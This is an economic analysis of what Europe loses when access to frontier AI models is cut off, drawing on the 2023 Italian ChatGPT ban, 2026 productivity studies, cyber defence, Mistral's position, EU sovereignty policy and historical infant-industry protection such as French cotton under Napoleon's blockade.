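The closest thing to an experiment on losing access took place in Italy in spring 2023, after the country's data-protection authority decided that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses on March 31 and restored it on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data. Because the ban came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the Italian economy, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had ChatGPT, a method known as difference-in-differences.

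Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the likelihood of a release fell by about 50% among Italian users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

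The headline 50% drop in releases is based on rare events. These users published a release on only 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error that Kreitmeir and Raschky report implies a plausible range for the drop of roughly 10% to 90%. The users' total activity on GitHub didn't fall, and users without an organisation showed no effect.

A year later the same economists replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and measured several kinds of productive activity over four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something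 in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but were less likely to close issues (bug reports and requests), though that effect is only weakly significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT held beginners back because they couldn't spot its mistakes. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They concede that ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

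Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale of relative interest, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky. The average rise over the working week was 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, a form of encrypted routing that is hard to block, rose by about 9%. These tools worked because OpenAI was blocking users by location. They would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two models everywhere.

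Italian programmers also kept other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology and is designed for code. The study therefore measures the loss of one product among several, as happened in June 2026. Kreitmeir and Raschky include Google's Bard among the alternatives, but *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google did not launch Bard in the European Union until July 2023.

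Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in Europe, matched by industry, size and profitability. During the ban, Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI (information and professional services) did about 9% worse than less exposed ones, after allowing for the corresponding difference among the matched firms. Smaller and newer firms also did about 7% worse than larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

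A month of lost productivity can't explain a 9% fall in share value. If a firm is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would lower its value by only about half a percent. Investors must have feared longer-lasting losses, unless other events hit the same firms that month. The exposed firms' shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues link to uncertainty about future privacy rules. A short cut-off may therefore hurt firms mainly by making customers and investors doubt that access will last.

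The same economists found a more direct effect on financial analysts. Those based in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast than analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. The peer-reviewed *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that forecasts became less accurate, and that the effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. This is probably the best evidence from Italy that losing a model slows down people who rely on it.

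None of these numbers applies directly to a cut-off today. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and programmers copied its answers from a chat window. Wrong answers explain much of the odd result for beginners, and models have become far more reliable at code since then. People now also give models whole tasks, so they would lose more if access were cut.

### Code written and software released in 2026

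*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company put no limit on spending, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, soon became the main tool. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. The average developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 before the order.

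Part of that rise would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with coworkers whose AI use did not change that month as a control. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They consider even this an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually well suited to AI. In a less cautious version of the analysis, the gain built up slowly, from about 1.5 times the old output after three months to twice the old output after nine.

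If these developers lost AI completely and returned to their old pace, their output would fall by about a third. It might fall further for a while, since people who rely on AI can lose some of their own skill. But an order like June's takes away only the newest model, and the loss from that can't be estimated from this study. Three new Claude models came out during the period, and He and colleagues could not separate their effects from the general rise in use.

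Developers who adopt AI tools increase their code output more than their output of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each adopter of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool up to autonomous agents made 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work. However, they worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

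Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people do between writing code and releasing it: reviewing the changes, deciding what belongs in the product and preparing the release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. When people are the bottleneck, faster coding adds little to the final product, so losing some of that speed has little effect on it.

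The figures allow a rough estimate of how much output developers would lose by going back to older tools. With only autocomplete, an older kind of tool that suggests code as the programmer types, developers made about 40% more commits and published 10% more releases than without AI. A developer who went back from autonomous agents to autocomplete would therefore make half as many commits but publish only about 15% fewer releases. That is a much bigger step back than from Fable 5 to the previous Claude model, so the 10% difference in the starting case above probably overstates how much finished software would be lost by going back one model generation. It could easily understate the loss in the amount of code written.

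Both studies measure how much developers produce, not its value. Demirer and colleagues also lack data on software that companies write for internal use, which is very important to banks and carmakers. The gains may be even smaller across programming as a whole, since the data release for Daniotti and colleagues' study (2026) reports a 3.6% rise in quarterly code contributions.

### Are the substitutes good enough?

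Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, argued a week into the shutdown that Europe was not much worse off. He wrote that most tasks in the European economy, apart from some cyber defence, don't need the most capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. Many firms already choose cheaper Chinese models over the leading American ones because they want a model that is good enough for the job. He expected the loss to compound only if the restriction lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened significantly.

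Shamir calls GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5, and the Artificial Analysis index supports this fairly well. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's customers could still use, scored close behind Fable 5.

Not everyone who tried Fable 5 thought the difference was small. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, co-written for the newsletter Silicon Continent, Grimm calls going back to Opus 4.8 "painful", even for tasks where it had seemed helpful before. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so this is a first impression, and people often exaggerate the merits of something they have just lost.

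Grimm's more important argument is that in competitive settings, such as lawsuits, job applications, financial trading and rivalry between firms, a small improvement in performance can bring a very large increase in payoff. Suppose a Dutch engineering firm bids for a contract and its proposal scores 89 points against an American rival's 90. The firm's work is about 1% worse, but it loses the whole contract, an effect that a calculation based on average productivity leaves out.

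The argument applies most strongly to firms whose competitors keep the better model. If two law firms in Lisbon argue a case against each other and both lose access, neither gains an advantage, and their clients get slightly worse work at most. Steep returns therefore make a cut-off much more harmful for exporters, software companies and traders than for hairdressers, local builders or town halls. Even for exporters, part of the harm arises only if the order bars foreigners while American rivals keep access, rather than shutting the model down for everyone.

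European companies mostly behave as though model quality matters. Francesca Musiani of the French research centre CNRS says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most put AI adoption, productivity and competitive performance ahead of sovereignty. Many firms stay with American suppliers despite the risk of a cut-off, so either they value the difference in quality or they find switching too much trouble, and a real cut-off would hurt them in either case.

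Shamir is probably right about the average European firm over a few weeks, and Grimm about the minority of firms that compete internationally and use AI at the limit of what models can do. They disagree less about the long run, because Shamir agrees that Europe will need frontier access to keep its industry from falling into a lower tier of productivity. The size of Grimm's minority is unknown. Snabe finds that European companies mainly use AI for text, marketing and administration, which suggests that the minority is small today and will grow if his plans for industrial AI succeed.

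### Why June is a poor test

The 18 days without Fable 5 are a poor measure of what Europe loses when access is cut. Customers had used the model for only three days, so there was hardly any established use to disrupt. Other capable models were available throughout. Many people, including Shamir, expected the shutdown to end soon, so they had little reason to rebuild their systems.

Americans also lost access in June, so nobody can compare Europeans who lost the model with Americans who kept it. The Italian ban is more informative because programmers in Austria and France could serve as a control group. The shared loss in June also meant that European firms suffered none of the competitive disadvantage that Grimm describes. An order that a developer could apply to foreigners alone would hurt Europe more, even if it lasted no longer.

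An effect of the expected size would be too small to show up in economic statistics anyway. In the starting case, the shutdown would have lowered European output in the second quarter of 2026 by about 0.04%, while statistical offices usually publish quarterly growth to the nearest tenth of a percent. Only data from inside firms, such as the tool logs that He and colleagues used, could show it.

The European Commission said in mid-June that it was assessing the practical impact, The Decoder reported. The Decoder, IO+ and Raconteur reported reactions from officials, researchers and business analysts, but none of the three gave a measured loss for a European firm. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because companies rarely disclose a brief drop in their programmers' productivity.

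### Cyber defence

When a security team loses a model such as Mythos, some software flaws go unfixed for longer. The harm depends on what attackers do in that time, so 18 days without the model may do no harm, or may end with criminals shutting down a hospital's computers. An average loss per day is therefore a poor measure of this risk.

Early access to Mythos gave the companies in Project Glasswing a head start in fixing their software before similarly capable models became common. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls such tools a game-changer for defenders if access is reliable. It also reports that average repair times fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. Mythos did not exist then, so that improvement came from older tools, which European defenders would keep if they lost only the newest model.

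Europeans also benefit from Mythos without having access to it. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in its operating system or browser and publishes a fix, a ministry in Vienna gets the update too. Software used mainly in Europe, such as a national tax system or a German manufacturer's control programs, doesn't benefit in this way unless a European team can run the model on it. Defenders of these systems would lose the most if access were cut.

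European institutions had little time with Mythos before June. EU institutions were among the foreign bodies that struggled to get access after the April launch, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*, citing Politico. In early June the EU agreed with Anthropic that ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, would get access, the German Marshall Fund reports. Shamir puts Europe about two months behind the first American organisations. The Commerce Department's letter arrived only days after the agreement, so ENISA can have used the model very little by then, if at all. A European agency that depended on Mythos would also have gone without it for more than 18 days, because Anthropic had restored it only to American organisations when the controls ended.

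The alternatives have improved since June because Mistral has released Large 4, which accepts some security tasks that American models refuse. Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, according to the German Marshall Fund. A European security team that loses Mythos can therefore still find many flaws but may miss those that only the strongest model would catch.

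Shamir quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that "Europe is better off without these models" because they pose serious cybersecurity risks and lack sufficient safeguards. Her argument has some merit, since a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for criminals, and both groups lost access in June.

Her argument is weaker for an order that bars only foreigners. ENISA would obey such an order, while an attacker could use a stolen American account. Withdrawing Fable 5 may not have removed much danger either, because attackers could have used another model if Anthropic's own tests are right. Salla's complaint about safeguards also applies much more to Fable 5, which anyone could buy, than to Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations. A government could keep Fable 5 off the market until its safeguards improved and still let ENISA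 use Mythos 5.

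## Could a cut-off strengthen European AI developers?

A cut-off removes the competitors that European developers find hardest to beat. If a bank in Madrid can't buy Claude, Mistral has a better chance of selling it a model, and the income could pay for a stronger one. The June order was too short and too narrow to shift much business this way, but it made the risk of losing access obvious. Mistral raised a record sum three months later. The EU had planned most of its measures before June, and they do more to help factories and hospitals adopt AI than to help European developers match the best American models.

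### The case for a benefit

Customers who lose an American model need a replacement, and some will pay extra for one that Washington can't switch off. Investors who see that demand may finance larger training runs. Governments may buy European models and speed up permits for data centres. European researchers at American laboratories would have a reason to go home, because an order like the one in June can bar them from models they helped to build.

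Several researchers made similar arguments in the first days of the shutdown, in statements that the Science Media Center published and The Decoder reported. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because the United States can shut off American models at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for Airbus-style joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said Europe needs several providers, since companies that publish their weights today may stop doing so. With only one European provider, a cut-off could leave customers facing a monopoly.

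European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, as *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Euronews, 2026) reported two days after the order. He also called the order a further illustration of why Europe needs technological sovereignty.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected more investment in European AI as the solution. He does not believe Europe can compete with the United States in developing models like Mythos or Fable 5, and would rather secure access to the American models. Jonas Geiping cited practical obstacles, saying that Mistral had fallen far behind over two years, Europe lacks large data centres, and German power generation has dropped to its 1985 level. Mistral's Large 4, released four months later, weakens his point about the company but does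 not affect his point about electricity.

Grimm argues in the newsletter Silicon Continent that a slightly better model can decide who wins a contract. This is also a reason to doubt that a cut-off would help European developers. Firms competing for such contracts would probably look for a way around the cut-off before settling for Mistral, and they are likely to be among the customers who spend the most on AI.

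*Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, published in the investor newsletter Air Street Press, concedes that Europe can't match American spending, but argues that a credible European model would make a cut-off survivable and strengthen Europe's negotiating position. Its author has invested in AI for a decade, so he has a stake in the conclusion. Still, the argument only requires Europe to limit the damage from a cut-off, which is much easier than winning the AI race.

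### Protecting an infant industry

Economists call the general idea the infant-industry argument. Firms in a young industry have high costs because they are still learning. Established foreign rivals undersell them, so they never get the sales they need to learn. A temporary tariff or import ban gives them a home market until they can compete.

The argument depends on learning by doing, the idea that producers improve by producing. Economists often describe this with a learning curve, on which each doubling of total past output cuts unit cost by a fixed percentage. Suppose the cut is 20% and a newcomer has made one sixty-fourth as much as its rival. The newcomer is six doublings behind, so its unit cost is 1 ÷ 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 3.8 times the rival's.

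Model developers learn in a similar way. Engineers learn from each training run which data and methods work, and from paying users where a model fails. But the leaders are learning too, and from far more customers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times that of a year earlier. Revenue is a crude measure of experience, but a protected developer would have to grow even faster than its rival to narrow the gap in experience.

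In 1848, John Stuart Mill accepted temporary protection only for industries that could later survive without it, a condition now called the Mill test. Mistral would pass it if enough customers stayed after American models returned. Many would have reason to leave, since OpenAI's budget model matches Mistral's Large 4 on average quality for about a quarter of the price. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines would have less reason to leave. Mistral has also survived since 2023 in open competition with American models. It therefore looks able to pass the Mill test as a supplier of models that customers control, but not yet as a rival for first place.

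The Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable added a stricter condition, that the later gains must exceed the cost of protection. Later gains count for less because the money spent on protection could have earned a return in the meantime. Suppose protection costs €1 billion a year for five years and the discount rate is 5%. To cover that cost, the gains that follow must reach about €0.7 billion a year if they last ten years, or about €2 billion a year if they last three.

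The gains from any single model don't last long. Models released in the six months to September 30 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*. A European developer protected by a cut-off would soon have to replace any model it had built, and only its staff, methods and data centres would keep their value for longer.

In a cut-off, AI users bear the cost of protecting developers. They lose 0.2% of output a year in the previous section's starting case. For an EU economy of roughly €18 trillion, that would be €36 billion a year, more than investors' €21 billion valuation of Mistral in September. The 0.2% is only illustrative, but the true loss would have to be much smaller for a long, complete cut-off to pass the Bastable test on developers' gains alone.

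Later economists added that protection makes sense only if other firms benefit from the learning too. If Mistral could keep all the gains, its investors would have good reason to cover its early losses. Some of what Mistral learns spreads to other firms, because it publishes model weights and its engineers change jobs. That is an argument for public support, but a subsidy can pay for the learning without depriving hospitals and carmakers of better models.

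### Why a cut-off protects badly

A tariff usually covers every foreign supplier of a product, and the government that sets it decides how long it lasts. The June order removed two of one company's models from sale but left its rivals' models available. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). A cloud customer who loses Claude can choose another model through the same account, so an order against a single developer would probably help its American rivals before it helped Mistral.

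Europe also has no say in how long the protection lasts. For example, an investor might consider putting €1 billion into a data centre and training run that would return €2 billion if Europe stays cut off and €0.6 billion if access comes back. The chance of a lasting cut-off would have to be about 29% for the project to break even, and an order that ended after 18 days gave investors little reason to put it that high. An American government could also restore access just as a European competitor became a threat.

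Even without a cut-off, a firm that worries about losing Claude may pay for a second supplier while it keeps using Claude, and that demand lasts as long as the worry does. Under the same assumption of a 5% chance each year of a year-long cut-off, the expected loss to the EU economy is €1.8 billion a year in the previous section's starting case and about €22 billion a year in its worst case. Because the loss grows with the square of the gap between models, European models that halved the gap would cut the expected loss by three-quarters, saving between €1.4 billion and €16 billion a year.

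The range is wide because the inputs are guesses, but it suggests that building European models can make sense as insurance even though a real cut-off would leave Europe worse off overall. Supporters of European AI who welcomed June as a wake-up call have a stronger case than anyone who would welcome a lasting loss of access.

### How much revenue could move

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $400 million. Even if Mistral's revenue has tripled since then, Anthropic's is more than 50 times as large.

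About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Europe's share must be smaller, because that third also includes Asia and other regions. The table shows what European developers would gain if a fifth of Anthropic's European sales moved to them, assuming that the split between regions has not changed and that customers spend as much as before.

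| Europe's share of Anthropic's revenue | European sales per year | A fifth of those sales | Compared with $50 billion of computing a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | $6.7 billion | $1.3 billion | 3% |
| One-sixth | $11.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 4% |
| One-third (upper limit) | $22.4 billion | $4.5 billion | 9% |

The last column needs some explanation. Anthropic's capital spending was just $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to OnlyCFO, which makes the diverted money look large. But Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so its rental contracts are a better guide to what it costs to compete. Daily Sabah puts these commitments at more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, an average of more than $50 billion a year. Muppidi and Hirsch count up to $807 billion, although Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. The yearly payments will probably be lower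 at first and rise later.

In the middle row, the diverted $2.2 billion would be more than five times Mistral's revenue in February. That would transform the company but still leave it much smaller than Anthropic. Mistral used fewer than 4,000 chips to train Large 4, which would cost about $120 million at the $30,000 per chip that Bruegel assumed for an older generation. Newer chips cost more, and most of the new income would go on serving the new customers, but Mistral could still afford several times as many chips. The insurance argument only requires Mistral to stay a close follower, and the extra revenue could help it do that.

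Mistral wouldn't receive all of this money. Some customers would choose a Chinese model, and others would download Large 4 and run it without buying anything else from Mistral. If the order covered every American developer, OpenAI's and Google's European customers would look for replacements too, and the sum could be several times larger. The cost to everyone who uses AI would also rise.

### What has changed for Mistral since June

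In September Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round together with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes it as the largest equity round by a European technology company. According to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026), Mistral had raised about €3.7 billion by early July, so this one round brought in almost as much as the previous three years.

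The sum is small by American standards. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in the year, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026). That is about 37 times as much. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June.

The timing fits the wake-up-call theory, and Mistral's announcement stresses that customers now want control over the AI they depend on. But the announcement doesn't mention the June order, and Mistral was already using independence as a selling point before then. In early July, 24matins described a strategy that combined open-weight models, heavy investment in European data centres and a plan to go public, which would have taken more than three weeks to put together. Investors from South Korea and the United States also had ordinary commercial reasons to back a fast-growing company.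 The shutdown probably made the round easier or larger, but nobody can tell by how much.

There is less evidence on orders. Mistral says it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. That total includes customers from before June, so it doesn't show how many came because of the shutdown. Mistral does use the fear of a cut-off to win business. When it presented Large 4 in October, it argued that companies and governments shouldn't depend on a supplier of closed models that could arbitrarily disable their cyber defences.

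Mistral's present computing capacity can't be a result of the September funding round. The company trained Large 4 for two months in its own European data centres, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*, and released the preview less than a month after the round. The chips must therefore have been running before the money arrived, and Mistral very likely ordered them before June. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, expects the model to improve as Mistral uses the new funds to expand its training capacity. That expansion would be the first capacity built that could plausibly be linked to the shutdown.

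Mistral has also changed what it offers. Hospodářské noviny's *Evropa si kupuje kontrolu* describes its shift from aiming to be Europe's OpenAI towards offering a platform for AI that customers control. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* describes a similar move, in which Mistral combines models, data centres and business software to build a position it can defend. This is sensible for a company with little chance of having the best model. It also suits the demand created by the threat of a cut-off, since customers who want protection against one care more about a reliable supplier than a top-ranked model.

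Mistral shares that demand with developers of other open-weight models. The most advanced ones have come mainly from China, and StartupCafe, relaying CNBC, reports that their use has grown rapidly worldwide. Europeans may have turned to Chinese models after June, but this growth doesn't prove it, because cheap models were already attracting customers before the order. A day before Mistral presented Large 4, the American start-up Reflection AI presented an open model that it says performs about as well as the Chinese GLM-5.2. Customers can therefore protect themselves against a cut-off by downloading a model that isn't European.

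### What the EU did before and after June

Most of the measures that the EU announced after June continued earlier work.

| Measure | Date | Origin | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package | June 3 | Before the cut-off | Legislative proposals under negotiation |
| Call for AI gigafactories | July 30 | Commission plan of February 2025 | No gigafactory built |
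| European Innovation Act | September 9 | EU strategies of 2025 | Proposal |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Late November | Proposed after the cut-off | Proposal |
| Blueprint for industrial AI | November 30 | Envoy appointed on June 3 | Recommendations, open for consultation |

The Commission proposed the Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before Lutnick's letter. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) describes its four parts: a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity over five to seven years and to make public bodies choose cloud services according to four levels of sovereignty.

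Those levels are the closest EU policy comes to infant-industry protection. A foreign-owned provider can qualify for the lowest level if it has a European establishment and keeps its servers and customer data in the EU. From the second level up, a foreign-controlled provider must show that it has safeguards against another country interrupting its service. The third level generally excludes foreign-controlled companies, though the draft would let the Commission recognise providers from countries it trusts. The fourth level excludes all foreign-controlled companies.

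The Commission expects about 70% of public-sector uses to need only the lowest level, 20% the second, 9% the third and 1% the highest. On those estimates, the rules would protect about 30% of these uses against a foreign shutdown and largely reserve about 10% for European suppliers. Most private companies would not have to follow them. The protected market would therefore be small, but it would be predictable, unlike one created by a cut-off, and predictability matters to anyone building a data centre.

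The gigafactories are meant to supply computing power for training large models. The July call aims to mobilise €20 billion, the same amount the Commission announced with the original plan in February 2025. By November von der Leyen spoke of around €30 billion for the seven planned sites, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Some of the increase may be a response to the events of June, but both totals rely on private investors as well as public money. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan as stalling. The plan has given European developers no additional chips so far.

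The European Innovation Act, which the Commission proposed on September 9, is also part of an older plan, a 2025 strategy for start-ups and growing companies. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund is more plausibly new. The Commission proposed it in late November, as part of a law on quantum technology, to address Europe's shortage of investment in technology, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. The fund doesn't exist yet, so it can't finance model developers.

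The clearest political effect was on national leaders. On November 13 the heads of the EU's 27 governments met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. European Council President António Costa listed competitiveness and AI sovereignty among the topics when he announced the summit. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) linked Europe's concern about dependence on the United States to the June cut-off. The leaders heard from Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI. Mensch told them that Europe has the technology and talent to lead but needs speed, funding and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA, décisif pour les décennies à venir* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted Europe to give its own companies their first large contracts.

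Large contracts may help developers more than grants because they bring in both revenue and the experience on which the infant-industry argument depends. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the leaders' background note included a question about how public-sector demand could support a European AI market. For funding, Costa pointed mainly to the next long-term EU budget and its proposed European Competitiveness Fund, but that budget does not start until 2028.

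Von der Leyen said that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment. The estimate covers much more than AI models, and no one had committed the money. The leaders agreed to return to AI on February 5, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. They will still be discussing how to pay for a response at that point, eight months after the order.

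### Frontier models or industrial use?

In her State of the Union speech on September 16, three months after the shutdown, von der Leyen said that Europe needs its own computing capacity, mainly for national security, but does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Like Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, she saw Europe's advantage in its data. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to her vision of Europe shaping the AI race, with sceptics noting that most leading developers are based elsewhere.

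The European Commission was already moving in this direction before the order. Its *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake* (2025) set out a plan in October 2025 to increase the use of AI in key industries and the public sector. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* shows that by spring 2026 the Commission had earmarked €1 billion for the plan in funding calls, alongside a competition for frontier AI. The Commission also appointed Snabe before the order, on June 3. Its *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* notes that he suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai while he serves as envoy. Both companies could gain from wider use of American AI in Europe.

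Snabe's blueprint of November 30 follows this approach but also includes European models. Six of its ten initiatives cover sectors: healthcare, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four cover the underlying technology: European AI models, tools for governing AI, computing capacity and semiconductors. Key4biz describes the aim as having enough European capacity to keep a choice of suppliers, without trying to build every part of the supply chain.

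The governance initiative may offer the most protection against a cut-off. According to maxvalle.it's *Intelligenza artificiale industriale* (2026), it would let companies control the models and agents they use and replace individual components without being tied to one supplier. A carmaker with such a system could replace Claude with Large 4 in its factories and lose some quality, but the factories would keep running. Building such a system costs much less than training a frontier model, and would also help Mistral win customers from its American rivals.

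Snabe would limit public funding to cases where the risk is too high for one company, the return is distant or the benefit is strategic. These criteria are close to the infant-industry tests, although "strategic" could cover almost anything. He also proposes shared industrial data, simpler rules and faster certification. The blueprint is not yet Commission policy. It is open for consultation until January 22, 2027, and the Commission plans to take stock in March.

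The Commission originally expected Snabe's report in March 2027. According to ioplus' *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026), the Commission brought the first recommendations forward because AI was developing so quickly, and did not give the June order as the reason. The order probably added to the urgency, but there is little sign that it turned EU policy towards building frontier models. Macron and Mensch pressed for that in Dublin, while the Commission's documents and speeches continued to put industrial use first.

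Experts consulted by the Commission's AI Office warned that models below the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones, according to a Commission summary, and said the EU must strengthen its ability to access, select and control frontier models. If European industry follows Snabe's advice and builds frontier models into its factories and hospitals, it will gain more from AI while it has access but lose more if it is cut off. Whether the gain is worth the risk depends on how soon the European models, data centres and switching tools in the same plan are ready. So far the Commission has mostly just proposed these, while companies can already use American models.

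## What happened when countries were denied technology before?

Countries that lost access to a foreign technology have sometimes built a lasting industry of their own, but it usually took most of a decade, and some never managed it. French cotton spinners became competitive during Napoleon's blockade of British goods. Europe's Ariane rocket won a large share of the world market after the United States put conditions on launching a European satellite. France had much less success in the 1960s, when the United States refused to supply a supercomputer for the French nuclear programme. China's response to American chip controls is still under way.

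### French cotton behind the blockade

Britain mechanised cotton spinning in the late 18th century, and France fell far behind. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spin several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French state sent industrial spies, subsidised machine builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. Even so, when the Napoleonic blockade began, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

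In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods to weaken Britain in the war. This protected French cotton spinners from British competition, but he had not meant to help them. He disliked their dependence on imported raw cotton, which he taxed heavily, and he offered a prize of one million francs for a machine that could spin flax. Because he protected the spinners by accident, the episode is unusually informative about the effects of protection. A government that protects an industry on purpose may choose one that would have succeeded anyway.

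The protection was also uneven. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the economist Réka Juhász (2015) used the differences between regions to measure its effect. Smugglers kept bringing British goods into France, but in the north they had to go through Heligoland or Gothenburg and then across Germany. In the south the British navy controlled the sea, and smugglers could use Gibraltar, Malta and, after the Spanish rose against Napoleon in 1808, the whole of Spain. Northern France had been the region closest to British suppliers, but goods now had to travel much farther to reach it, while little changed for the south.

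Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from 20 years of ship movements in a London shipping newspaper. She then worked out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Her main equation links that change to the growth of spinning:

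S<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + γ ln D<sub>it</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

S is the number of mechanical spindles, the parts that twist the thread, per thousand inhabitants of department i in year t (1803 or 1812), and D is the distance from London. α accounts for everything permanent about a department, such as its rivers, δ accounts for changes that affected all departments between the two years, and ε is the error. γ measures how much more spinning grew where the distance increased more. Juhász estimates γ at 33, so a department whose distance doubled gained about 23 more spindles per thousand inhabitants (33 × ln 2) than one whose distance stayed the same. She found no such pattern in wool or leather, which is evidence against a general boom in the north.

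The number of spindles across the French Empire rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. In the first three years, most of the growth in the better-protected areas came from new firms. Southern departments stagnated, and modern mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Buyers bore much of the cost. In one northern department, yarn sold for two to three times what it had cost in London before the blockade.

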